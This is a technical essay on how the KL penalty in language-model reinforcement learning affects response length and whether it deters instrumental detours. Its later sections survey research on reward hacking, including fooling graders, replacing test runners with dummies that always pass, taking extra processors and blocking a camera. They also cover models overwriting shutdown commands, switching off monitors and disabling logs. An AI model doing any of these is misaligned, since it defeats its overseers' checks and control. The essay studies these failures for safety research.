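The sum usually varies with the number of consequential choices. The average advantage at any prefix is zero, so $\log Z_t$ is zero where no possible next token affects the expected reward, and positive elsewhere. Routine tokens therefore add nothing to the sum, even if there are thousands of them. But of two responses with the same reward, the one with more points where the next token could affect the expected reward usually loses more probability relative to the reference.

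In the 50-step task, the token-level target at $\beta=0.1$ raises the success rate from 0.5% to only about 9%, while the response-level target reaches 99%. A correct early step hardly raises the expected reward because the reference would probably still fail later, so the update mostly changes the last few dozen steps. Using soft values instead of advantages would recover the response-level target, but estimating a soft value for every prefix is much harder than sampling complete responses.

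The low success rate matters less if training repeats the update. Once the last steps are reliable, the earlier ones have larger advantages, and the next update improves them. Over many rounds, the token-level target mainly changes the course of training, making long chains of uncertain steps slower to learn than short ones. Because this target uses average outcomes, an agent can still achieve it when its tools are unpredictable. The response-level target can require favorable tool outputs that the agent doesn't control.

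### References that move

Repeated updates raise the question of what each one uses as its reference. In Zhang's method, it is the policy that generated the samples, so the reference moves as training proceeds. Each exact response-level update multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes. After $n$ updates from a starting policy $\pi_0$, the result is

$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

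This is the tilted distribution for the original reference with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$, so the break-even reward for a gap of $\Delta$ nats falls from $\beta\Delta$ to $\beta\Delta/n$. For the earlier 1,000-token check at $\beta=0.05$, a hundred updates lower the break-even reward from 6.7 to 0.067. At $\beta=0.1$, a success rate of one in a million rises to about 2% after one update and to 99.8% after two.

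Every exact update preserves the odds between equally rewarded trajectories, so moving the reference does not by itself favor either long or short responses. It does remove the lasting protection against unlikely steps, because a sufficiently long training run can make any steps that raise the reward worthwhile, however small the increase.

Real updates are inexact, and fixed and moving references respond differently to the errors. Suppose sampling noise happens to make long correct answers slightly more common. With a fixed reference, the penalty pulls their odds back toward the original ratio. A moving reference incorporates the change, so the penalty in the next update pulls toward the new ratio instead. These errors can accumulate, so the length distribution may drift even when length has no effect on the reward.

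Agents are often trained on samples from several versions of the policy because their episodes finish at unpredictable times. Zhang shows that each version defines its own target, and that a policy trained on all of them ends up at a compromise between those targets. Long episodes are more likely to come from older versions, so their reference may include fewer updates than the reference for short episodes. This could delay learning about long trajectories in particular.

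Other methods move the reference more gradually. ProRL, which Liu and colleagues mention, periodically resets the reference to a more recent policy. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average, which shifts the reference's parameters a small fraction of the way toward the current policy's at each update. In their search experiment, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with this average raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%.

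Their analysis also shows that when the reference is a moving average, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from its starting point. If the reward keeps pushing the parameters in one direction, a policy with a fixed reference moves until the penalty balances the push, then stops. A moving-average reference follows the policy, so the distance between them settles at a constant while both keep moving.

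A developer can combine a moving reference with a fixed one. Suppose each update penalizes divergence from the original model with strength $\beta_0$ and divergence from the previous policy with strength $\beta_1$. Once the policy stops changing, the second penalty is zero. The only policy that such exact updates leave unchanged is the original model's tilted distribution with coefficient $\beta_0$. The moving reference affects the intermediate policies but not this endpoint, so the break-even reward for an unlikely step remains $\beta_0$ times its gap, however long training continues.

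## Measured effects of the penalty on response length

The most direct way to measure how the penalty affects length is to train the same model with and without it. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this for English-to-Chinese translation in *MT-R1-Zero*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning and then a translation, within 1,024 tokens. The reward combined a format check with a score from COMETKiwi, a network that rates translation quality. They ran the experiment three times, comparing $\beta=0.01$ with $\beta=0$.

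Without the penalty, the average response became shorter at first, then fluctuated and trended upward. The penalty limited this later growth. Translation quality depended little on length, since even the unpenalized runs made large gains in the first 400 steps, before most of the increase in length. In a separate comparison, a model trained without required reasoning scored 69.6 on COMETKiwi, and one trained with it scored 69.4.

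This result has two possible explanations. The penalty might discourage long responses, in which case it would resist only growth. Or it might hold the policy near the reference model's lengths, in which case it would resist change in either direction. If the reward hardly depends on length, the exact optimum stays near the reference lengths, while at $\beta=0$ nothing in the objective determines the length.

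GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group but doesn't rescale the penalty, so a coefficient of $\beta$ acts roughly like $\beta$ times that standard deviation on the original reward scale. If the scores for one sentence have a standard deviation of 0.05, $\beta=0.01$ acts like 0.0005. A policy that raises the share of long responses from 10% to 90%, and otherwise copies the reference, has a divergence of 1.76 nats. This lowers the objective by about 0.0009 on a quality scale of 0 to 1. Such a small penalty could not outweigh a noticeable benefit from longer reasoning, so either longer reasoning brought almost no benefit or the penalty slowed training as a whole.

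### Mathematics and code

Experiments on mathematics mostly agree with the translation result. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with PPO, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and no KL penalty. Reward and response length both rose throughout training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that adding KL regularization to this setup significantly restricted length growth.

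*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared two positive coefficients on mathematics. The model trained with $\beta=0.0001$ performed better and gave longer responses than the one trained with $\beta=0.001$. The paper suggests that longer responses may have helped. In both of these experiments, the weaker penalty let the policy move further toward the reward, so if longer responses tended to earn more reward, they would become more common even if the penalty did not directly disfavor length.

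When the reward shortens responses, the two explanations predict opposite effects. A penalty that disfavors length would speed up the shortening, while one that pulls the model toward the reference would slow it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trains models on code by rewarding their own certainty instead of correct answers, which often makes responses collapse to very short ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and one measure of certainty, a penalty of $\beta=0.005$ moderately slowed this collapse, and the run ended with longer responses than the run at $\beta=0$.

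With another reward, based on token entropy, responses in an unpenalized run collapsed to the maximum length. The penalty prevented this, but responses collapsed to short ones instead. The same coefficient was therefore associated with longer responses in one setting and shorter ones in the other. A fixed deduction per token would not explain the increase in length, although the penalty did not keep response lengths close to the reference's in either setting.

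### Null results and unstable runs

Several other comparisons found that the penalty had little effect on accuracy, but they did not compare lengths. *iGRPO* (2026) varied $\beta$ between 0 and 0.001, found only marginal gains, and recommends omitting the penalty. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO at $\beta=0.001$ with GRPO without the penalty. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 71.4% of problems with the penalty and 70.8% without it, while a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.7% with it and 42.4% without it.

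*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a larger effect in a comparison of $\beta=0.001$ and $\beta=0$ during continued training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell quickly toward zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on competition mathematics also leveled off.

The low divergence alone does not mean that the penalty was too strong. If the reference solves a problem half the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.001$ has a total divergence of 0.69 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, this averages 0.00007 nats per token, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on a graph. But that policy would also solve the problem almost every time, so the penalized run's lack of further improvement suggests that it stopped well short of the optimum.

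Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the training program and the program that generates text computed increasingly different token log-probabilities in a run without the penalty, and the reward then crashed. The run with the penalty remained stable. A difference in response length between two such runs could therefore come from the crash.

### Rewards that favor long answers

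Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) had already linked weaker penalties to longer answers in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences for dialogues and for summaries of Reddit posts, with the penalty strength $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model.

In the training data, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet the models trained with standard DPO wrote answers that averaged about twice the length of those in the data. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how a weak preference for length could have a large effect. If the reward implied by the data rises by 0.005 per token, an extra 100 tokens multiply an answer's odds by 2.7 at $\beta=0.5$, but by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.05$.

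Park and colleagues also tested whether length simply tracked divergence from the reference, and found only a weak correlation. When they added an explicit length penalty to DPO and trained with a smaller $\beta$, the models matched the average length of those trained at $\beta=0.5$ but diverged further. A GPT-4 judge also preferred these models' answers more often, with win rates up by nearly 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries.

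Later experiments also suggest that the reward contributes to long responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B with learned reward models and a limit of 512 tokens. With PPO and no KL penalty, response lengths approached the limit. Adding the penalty shortened responses, but so did changing the reward to the lowest score from four reward models. Because of the limit, the results don't show how long the unpenalized responses would have become.

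Holding the KL coefficient constant isolates the effect of the reward better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at $\beta=0.02$ and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 units of reward per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. The length penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the KL penalty and the reward model alone did not cause these side effects.

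Average response length can also hide which part of the response is growing. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) measured the reasoning and the final answer separately. Without a length penalty, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the answers grew rapidly. The paper attributes this growth to a flaw in the reward that favored longer responses. With the penalty, the two parts grew more evenly and the answers were shorter.

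### Averaging the policy loss over each response

Even when the reward depends only on correctness, GRPO's division of the reward term by response length should make correct responses shorter and wrong ones longer. Samineni and colleagues measured the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Under GRPO at $\beta=0.001$, correct responses became slightly longer, while wrong responses became shorter at first and then much longer.

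Another experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a model's own responses, raising the probability of correct ones and lowering that of wrong ones. This method had no KL penalty, but it produced the same growth in the length of wrong responses. When the model was trained only on correct responses, the lengths of correct and wrong responses stayed roughly constant. The growth therefore seems to depend on learning from wrong responses, not on the KL penalty.

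Part of the growth could come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong. As a model improves, a larger share of its mistakes are on hard problems, where models tend to write more. The model trained only on correct responses solved fewer problems, so more of its wrong responses were probably on easier ones. Averaging the loss also does not explain why correct responses became slightly longer under GRPO, since it should have made them shorter.

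*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about PPO, which can also average its loss over a response's tokens. When the final reward is negative, spreading it over more tokens lowers the loss. In the paper's experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems with a limit of 20,000 tokens, the loss fell as responses grew. This fits the argument, but a correlation in such a small experiment doesn't show that the averaging caused the growth.

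### Length limits and stopping times

A limit on response length can change behavior much more than a small KL penalty can. If the limit cuts off a response before its final answer, the response gets no reward, even if its reasoning was sound. *ThinkPrune* (2025) uses this effect to shorten reasoning, and also states the limit in the prompt.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary GRPO with training under two such limits. The table gives scores and average token counts on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and on the easier MATH-500 after 800 training steps.

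| Training | Competition problems: score / tokens | MATH-500: score / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0 / 12,885 | 87.2 / 5,788 |
| Limit of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 / 6,684 | 87.6 / 2,918 |
| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 / 3,419 | 86.5 / 1,438 |

The tighter limit cut the length on both sets by roughly three quarters. It lowered the score by 8.5 points on the harder set and by less than one point on the easier one. Comparing two KL coefficients therefore requires using the same limit in both runs and setting it high enough that few responses reach it.

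The measured effect also depends on when training stops. If Feng and colleagues had stopped their unpenalized runs at step 400, they would have seen little of the later growth. In the 7-billion-parameter run by Hu and colleagues, reward and length both began to rise faster around step 680. A penalty that only slowed learning could delay such a change past the end of the run. The penalized model would then have shorter responses, even if both runs would eventually have reached the same length.

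The reward's effect on length can also change during a run. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training with explicit length penalties. The correlation was negative early on and weakened later. By the covariance rule, a weaker negative correlation means the correctness reward does less to shorten responses. Stronger length penalties also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

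### How closely models follow an exponential tilt

All these comparisons use average length, and a policy could have the same average length as $\pi^*$ but a different distribution. Most runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' two-number task departed from $\pi^*$, but a recent study of a different behavior found a much closer fit to an exponential tilt.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)." They used 800 questions per model and sampled 200 or 500 responses to each version of a question. To approximate the distribution of answers with the hint, they took the distribution without it, multiplied the probability of the suggested answer by a single factor, and renormalized. This removed 95% to 99% of the mean KL error, leaving less than 0.013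 nats.

These figures are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear, because each question has only four possible answers and the factor makes the suggested answer's probability match exactly. The remaining error therefore depends only on whether the other three answers kept their relative odds. A stricter test predicted responses to one source of hints from responses to two others. For Qwen 3.5-2B, letting susceptibility to hints vary by question reduced the error from 0.057 to 0.015 nats.

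The study compares hinted and unhinted answers from the same trained model, whereas the formula for $\pi^*$ relates a trained model to its reference on the same prompt. The close fit therefore does not show that reinforcement learning reached the tilted distribution.

Guo and colleagues explored the connection with a small transformer on an artificial task. They rewarded it with 1 for choosing the suggested answer, using a KL penalty at $\beta=0.6$ against a frozen reference. At the optimum, training would raise the log-odds of that answer by $1/0.6$, or 1.67, on every hinted prompt. But the model's answers to unhinted prompts changed as well, although this stage of training included none, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The difference between hinted and unhinted log-odds after training is therefore

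$$\Delta=A+B-C$$

where $A$ is the difference before training, $B$ is the change on hinted prompts, and $C$ is the change on unhinted prompts. Response lengths could change in the same indirect way on prompts outside the training set. A measurement on a separate benchmark would then include changes that the formula does not cover.

### A test with equal rewards

To separate a length cost from an effect of reward, a researcher can compare trajectories that earn the same reward. For one prompt and one reward value $r$, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's distribution of lengths:

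$$\pi^*(L\mid r)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(L\mid r)$$

This holds even if longer responses succeed more often. A reward penalty of $c$ per step would instead add $-cL/\beta$ to the log-ratio of the two sides, and an unavoidable drift of $d$ nats per token would add $-dL$. The table shows how each cause would change the lengths of correct and wrong responses, relative to the reference's responses to the same prompt.

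| Cause | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL penalty with a correctness reward | Same lengths | Same lengths |
| Cost per step, or unavoidable drift | Shorter | Shorter |
| GRPO's averaging of the policy loss | Shorter | Longer |

The test needs only samples and their scores. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's correct responses to a prompt are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 400 tokens. A penalty equivalent to 0.001 nats per token would shorten their mean by 160 tokens. With 64 correct responses from each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 71 tokens. Averaging over 100 similar prompts would reduce it to about 7 tokens.

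The researcher would have to sample both models with the same settings and length limit. With a learned reward model, the researcher would also have to match responses by the score used in training, because two answers that people consider equally good may have different scores. A run at $\beta=0$ is also necessary, because if lengths shift among equally rewarded responses in that run too, the KL penalty did not cause the shift. Several random seeds would help, since at $\beta=0$ the objective does not determine these lengths.

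Feng and colleagues and Dai and colleagues report average lengths over all responses, which combine changes within each reward level with changes in how often each reward occurs. Samineni and colleagues provide a better test by reporting lengths separately for correct and wrong responses. If the penalty's bias against extra steps were the dominant influence on length, both groups should have become shorter under GRPO, but neither did. The penalty could still have a small shortening effect, because those averages pool different problems and the paper gives no matching lengths for GRPO without the penalty.

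## Whether the penalty discourages long detours toward a goal

A common worry about advanced AI is that very different goals favor the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding interruption. This is called instrumental convergence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, notes that experimenters often measure instrumental convergence as a tendency to escape human control. In one such test, models solving a series of math problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down halfway through.

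An undiscounted terminal reward does not penalize preparation. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task can first take 40 actions to get administrator access without reducing that reward, and it benefits if the access makes success more likely. A discount of 0.99 per action would lower the value of the reward by about a third over those 40 actions. If the KL penalty had a similar effect, it would discourage long detours without anyone having to foresee them.

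### The odds of taking a detour

Suppose an agent can attempt a task directly or after a detour of $k$ preparatory actions. Under the reference model, the two routes have probabilities $p_{\text{direct}}$ and $p_{\text{detour}}$, each summed over all the ways to word and order the actions. The detour raises the chance of success by $\Delta$, and luck decides whether an attempt on either route succeeds. The corrected recursion for random results then gives

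$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{detour})}{\pi^*(\text{direct})}=\frac{\Delta}{\beta}-G,\qquad G=\log\frac{p_{\text{direct}}}{p_{\text{detour}}}$$

Any positive $\Delta$ makes the detour more common than under the reference. It becomes more common than the direct route only if $\Delta$ exceeds $\beta G$, the break-even reward for the whole group of detours. The number of actions $k$ doesn't appear in either condition, so extra actions matter only if they make the detour rarer under the reference.

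A single wording of a long detour can have a large break-even reward, such as the 6.7 for the earlier 1,000-token check at $\beta=0.05$. But if the reference policy takes the detour in some wording one time in ten, the log-probability gap is only 2.2 nats, and the break-even reward at the same $\beta$ is 0.11.

The table assumes that the agent succeeds 60% of the time directly and 90% of the time after the detour.

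| How often the reference takes the detour | Gap (nats) | Optimum, $\beta=0.05$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 29% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.04% | Almost 100% |

The optimal policy can favor a long detour made of routine actions over a short one that contains a single strange action. Suppose the reference goes straight to the task 90% of the time and starts a 40-action detour the other 10%, continuing it with probability 0.95 at each action. It then completes the detour 1.3% of the time, which puts the detour's log-probability 4.2 nats below the direct route's. If the detour earns 0.3 more reward and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy completes it nearly six times as often as it takes the direct route. If the same reward advantage came from one action that the reference takes once in a million attempts,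 such as switching off a monitor, the optimal policy would take the direct route about 2,200 times as often as that action.

A weak penalty barely discourages even that action. If the direct route always fails and the detour always succeeds, then at $\beta=0.001$ the detour is the more common route for any gap below 1,000 nats. An event with a surprisal of 1,000 nats has a probability of about $10^{-434}$. Even a detour that raises the success rate from 98% to 99% can overcome a gap of 10 nats, or odds of 22,000 to 1.

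These figures hold only if luck decides the outcome. If the agent's own choices decide it, the detour's odds can grow by at most the ratio of the two success rates. In the 60% and 90% example, a one-in-a-million detour then reaches at most about 1.5 in a million for any $\beta$. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, because training can remove some of their mistakes but can't make an unreliable tool reliable.

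### The case for restraint

At $\beta=0.05$, a one-in-a-million action has a break-even reward of 0.69, which is more than most detours could add to the success rate. Many actions that worry safety researchers, such as copying credentials or disabling a log, may be this rare in a reference model that developers have trained to behave well.

Training also can reinforce the detour only after sampling it. A run that samples a million trajectories has a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million detour, and no realistic chance of including one with a probability of $10^{-434}$. The 1,000-nat figure therefore describes the optimum, which training is unlikely to reach in one jump. Training could get there gradually if partial versions of the detour were more common and also raised the reward. The sampling limit exists even without a penalty, but the penalty strengthens it by keeping the policy's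 samples closer to the reference's.

Experiments show that the penalty can suppress reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model graded answers to grade-school math problems. Without regularization, the trained model learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, but the paper's own method, which penalizes large gradients, gave better final accuracy.

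The KL penalty can remove most of the benefit of training. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularization hacked the grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

An explicit per-step penalty doesn't always prevent long detours either. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended solution uses one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The reward for the second box equaled the penalty for 100 steps, and the detour took far fewer.

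Their remedy shortens the horizon over which training optimizes. Each action receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, but no credit for rewards from later steps. Trained this way, the agent didn't block the camera, but the detour reappeared as they lengthened the horizon. Unlike a KL penalty, this method removes the incentive for a detour that the overseer doesn't endorse, even if the reference model would often take it. But the agent also can't learn good long-term plans that the overseer fails to recognize, and it can still exploit flaws in the single-step reward.

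### References that already prepare

The argument that the penalty discourages detours is weakest when preparatory steps are ordinary. Agents that work in a terminal routinely install packages, request permissions and save backups, and developers train reference models on such tasks before the final stage of reinforcement learning. The gap for one more preparatory step may then be close to zero, or negative if starting work without it would be unusual. The penalty discourages detours even less if the reference moves with the policy, because $n$ exact updates act like a single update with coefficient $\beta/n$.

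Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied what happens when a model already shows an unwanted tendency in its better answers. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to do this with nine tendencies, including self-preservation and requests for resources. They had another model rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the rankings. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, all nine tendencies became more common.

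Hahm and colleagues' clearest numbers are for a harmless stand-in, the use of the word "AI". In a model that used the word in about half of its answers, keeping the best of 16 answers raised the rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. This selection adds at most 1.84 nats of divergence, which lowers the objective by only 0.09 at $\beta=0.05$, so a KL penalty of that size would do little to prevent such a change. The rate did not rise when answers with and without the word were equally good. The researchers built the correlation between the word and answer quality into their models, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces it.

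A commenter in *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, a forum discussion, argues that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It prevents gibberish, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to an egregious reward hack. The penalty also covers plans, because choosing a plan that the reference rarely chooses adds to the divergence. But always choosing a one-in-a-thousand plan adds only 6.9 nats in total if the model then carries it out as the reference would, while 100 tokens of gibberish at 10 nats each add 1,000. The commenter is therefore right that a penalty strong enough to keep the text fluent may do little to prevent an unusual plan.

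### An imitator that cannot rule anything out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a more theoretical reason for doubt. They assume that the reference model is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what people would do, and that there is a harmful course of action those people would never take. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator is uncertain what they would do, so it gives that action some probability. A policy trained for reward can then exploit that probability.

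Their main theorem uses an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis about human behavior, there is another that agrees with it until some new event occurs and then predicts reward-seeking actions. If this switch takes $n$ more bits to describe, the second hypothesis has at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first. The training data can't distinguish the two, because the event never occurs in it. A policy that seeks reward after the event therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most about $0.69n$ nats, no matter how long it continues.

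The divergence comes from entering the new behavior, so under the theorem a detour of any length adds only a fixed amount. At $\beta=0.001$ and with a reward between 0 and 1, the maximum divergence is 1,000 nats, enough for a switch of about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes of program. More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

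The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. It also concerns an imitator that no computer can run. Concluding that the policy is dangerous requires further assumptions, mainly that an agent can get nearly maximal reward only by unsafe means and is capable enough to recognize them.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy of the model played a teacher in a written conversation, and another played the student. The teacher earned an undiscounted reward for each student reply with positive sentiment until the transcript reached 256 tokens. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but the agent either learned nothing or ignored the penalty after finding a rewarding strategy. They instead gave the policy a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

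With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns. After several silent turns, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher switched to silence less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% of those with the 10-nat version.

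They also lengthened the episodes while keeping the total KL budget fixed, which lowered the average divergence per token. Silent turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A penalty that grew with every step would have pushed the behavior back toward normal. The experiment shows how a policy can enter an unusual pattern once and then follow it with little further penalty, although it doesn't involve a detour or any gain in power, and the student's replies earned rewards throughout the episode.

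Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, any policy diverges at least as much from the pessimistic imitator as from the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

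The main objection in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* was that a penalty on unfamiliar steps applies to harmful and ingenious detours alike. One commenter pointed out that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps toward it themselves. Another suggested also penalizing divergence between summaries of the transcripts, where repeated silence would stand out. The divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between full texts, so this would in effect penalize unusual plans more heavily than unusual wording.

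### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a failure that doesn't depend on the reference being an imitator. The paper models the reward as the true value of an outcome plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while barely diverging from the reference, yet are no better than it in true value.

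Suppose the reference gets a reward above one million once in $10^{12}$ attempts. A policy that raises this rate to once in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average reward, but only 0.00015 nats to its divergence. If the tail stays this heavy, shifting probability to ever rarer and larger errors gives the same average gain with a divergence that approaches zero. The normalizer $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

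This cannot happen when the reward is bounded, as in any pass-or-fail task. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent. A commenter in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a discussion of the result, argued that true value may be as heavy-tailed as the error, and that without independence we can predict almost nothing about the outcome.

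The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama 2's ordinary responses, but its log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340 nats. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

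Even this sequence would be worth using at a small enough $\beta$. At $\beta=0.001$, a policy that always wrote it would lose 1.34 to the penalty and gain 1.90 in reward, so it would score higher than the untrained model. It would not be optimal, since ordinary good responses offer more reward per nat. But at this coefficient, the penalty alone can't exclude an output that the reference would essentially never produce.

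### Evidence on instrumental behavior

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of $\beta$ on resource-seeking or self-preservation, though several recent studies come close.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on coding tasks with exploitable grading and no KL penalty. Some exploits needed preparation. GPT-OSS, for example, learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. They then used a new task to test whether a model would speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it was supposed to have. It did so more and more as training on the other tasks went on. Tests of broader misalignment, such as sabotage, showed almost no change.

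The trained models often failed to look for exploits in unfamiliar settings, and Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight length penalty during training may have contributed. They also describe a related replication by the UK AI Security Institute, which found inconsistent misalignment after reward hacking and linked the KL penalty to reasoning that did not reflect the model's later actions. If that link holds, the KL penalty could make a detour harder to notice without making it less likely.

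Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 checkpoints during its training. Each time, they gave it the same 76 scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior, and used another model to judge whether its answers showed instrumental reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
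|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, final | 11.8% |

The final drop shows that long training on checkable answers need not increase this kind of reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues list the constraint to a reference among the possible explanations, but they did not vary it. They also note that a correct answer in mathematics or code gives little direct incentive to acquire resources. In that case, $\Delta$ in the detour formula is close to zero, so the optimal policy leaves the odds of a detour almost unchanged, however strong the penalty is. The scenarios test only what the model writes, which may differ from what it does. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200.

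A direct test would need tasks that have detours of several lengths and where extra access raises the success rate by a known amount. A researcher could train the same agent at several values of $\beta$ and compare how often it takes each detour with how often the reference does. At the exact optimum, when success depends on luck, the log-odds of taking a detour rise by $\Delta/\beta$ over the reference, whatever the detour's length. If the penalty discouraged delay itself, the log-odds would rise less for longer detours.
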